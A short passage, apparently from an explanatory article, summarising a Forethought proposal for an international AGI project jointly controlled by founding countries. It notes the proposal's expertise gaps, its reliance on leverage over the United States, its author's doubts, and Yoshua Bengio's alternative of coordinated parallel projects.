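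The plan would also bring in some of the outsiders that a national monopoly lacks, because each founder could send its own testers, whose careers would not depend on the American government. But founders need expertise to use their votes well. To decide sensibly whether to deploy a model, New Zealand's government would have to either employ people who understood the safety case or trust another country's specialists. Britain is the only one of the other founders known so far to have a large team with this kind of experience.

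Forethought admits that many of the demands the plan relies on seem unlikely today. For example, chipmaking countries might have to threaten to withhold equipment from the United States to get a share of control. The plan's author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. China could join later but would not be a founder, so the race with China might continue.

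An international body could run several projects. A reader in the online discussion prefers computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition that coordinates the development of several AGIs, training them at the same time on separate machines. The members could agree on when they would all stop, and each project would still have specialists outside it who understood frontier models well enough to find its mistakes.
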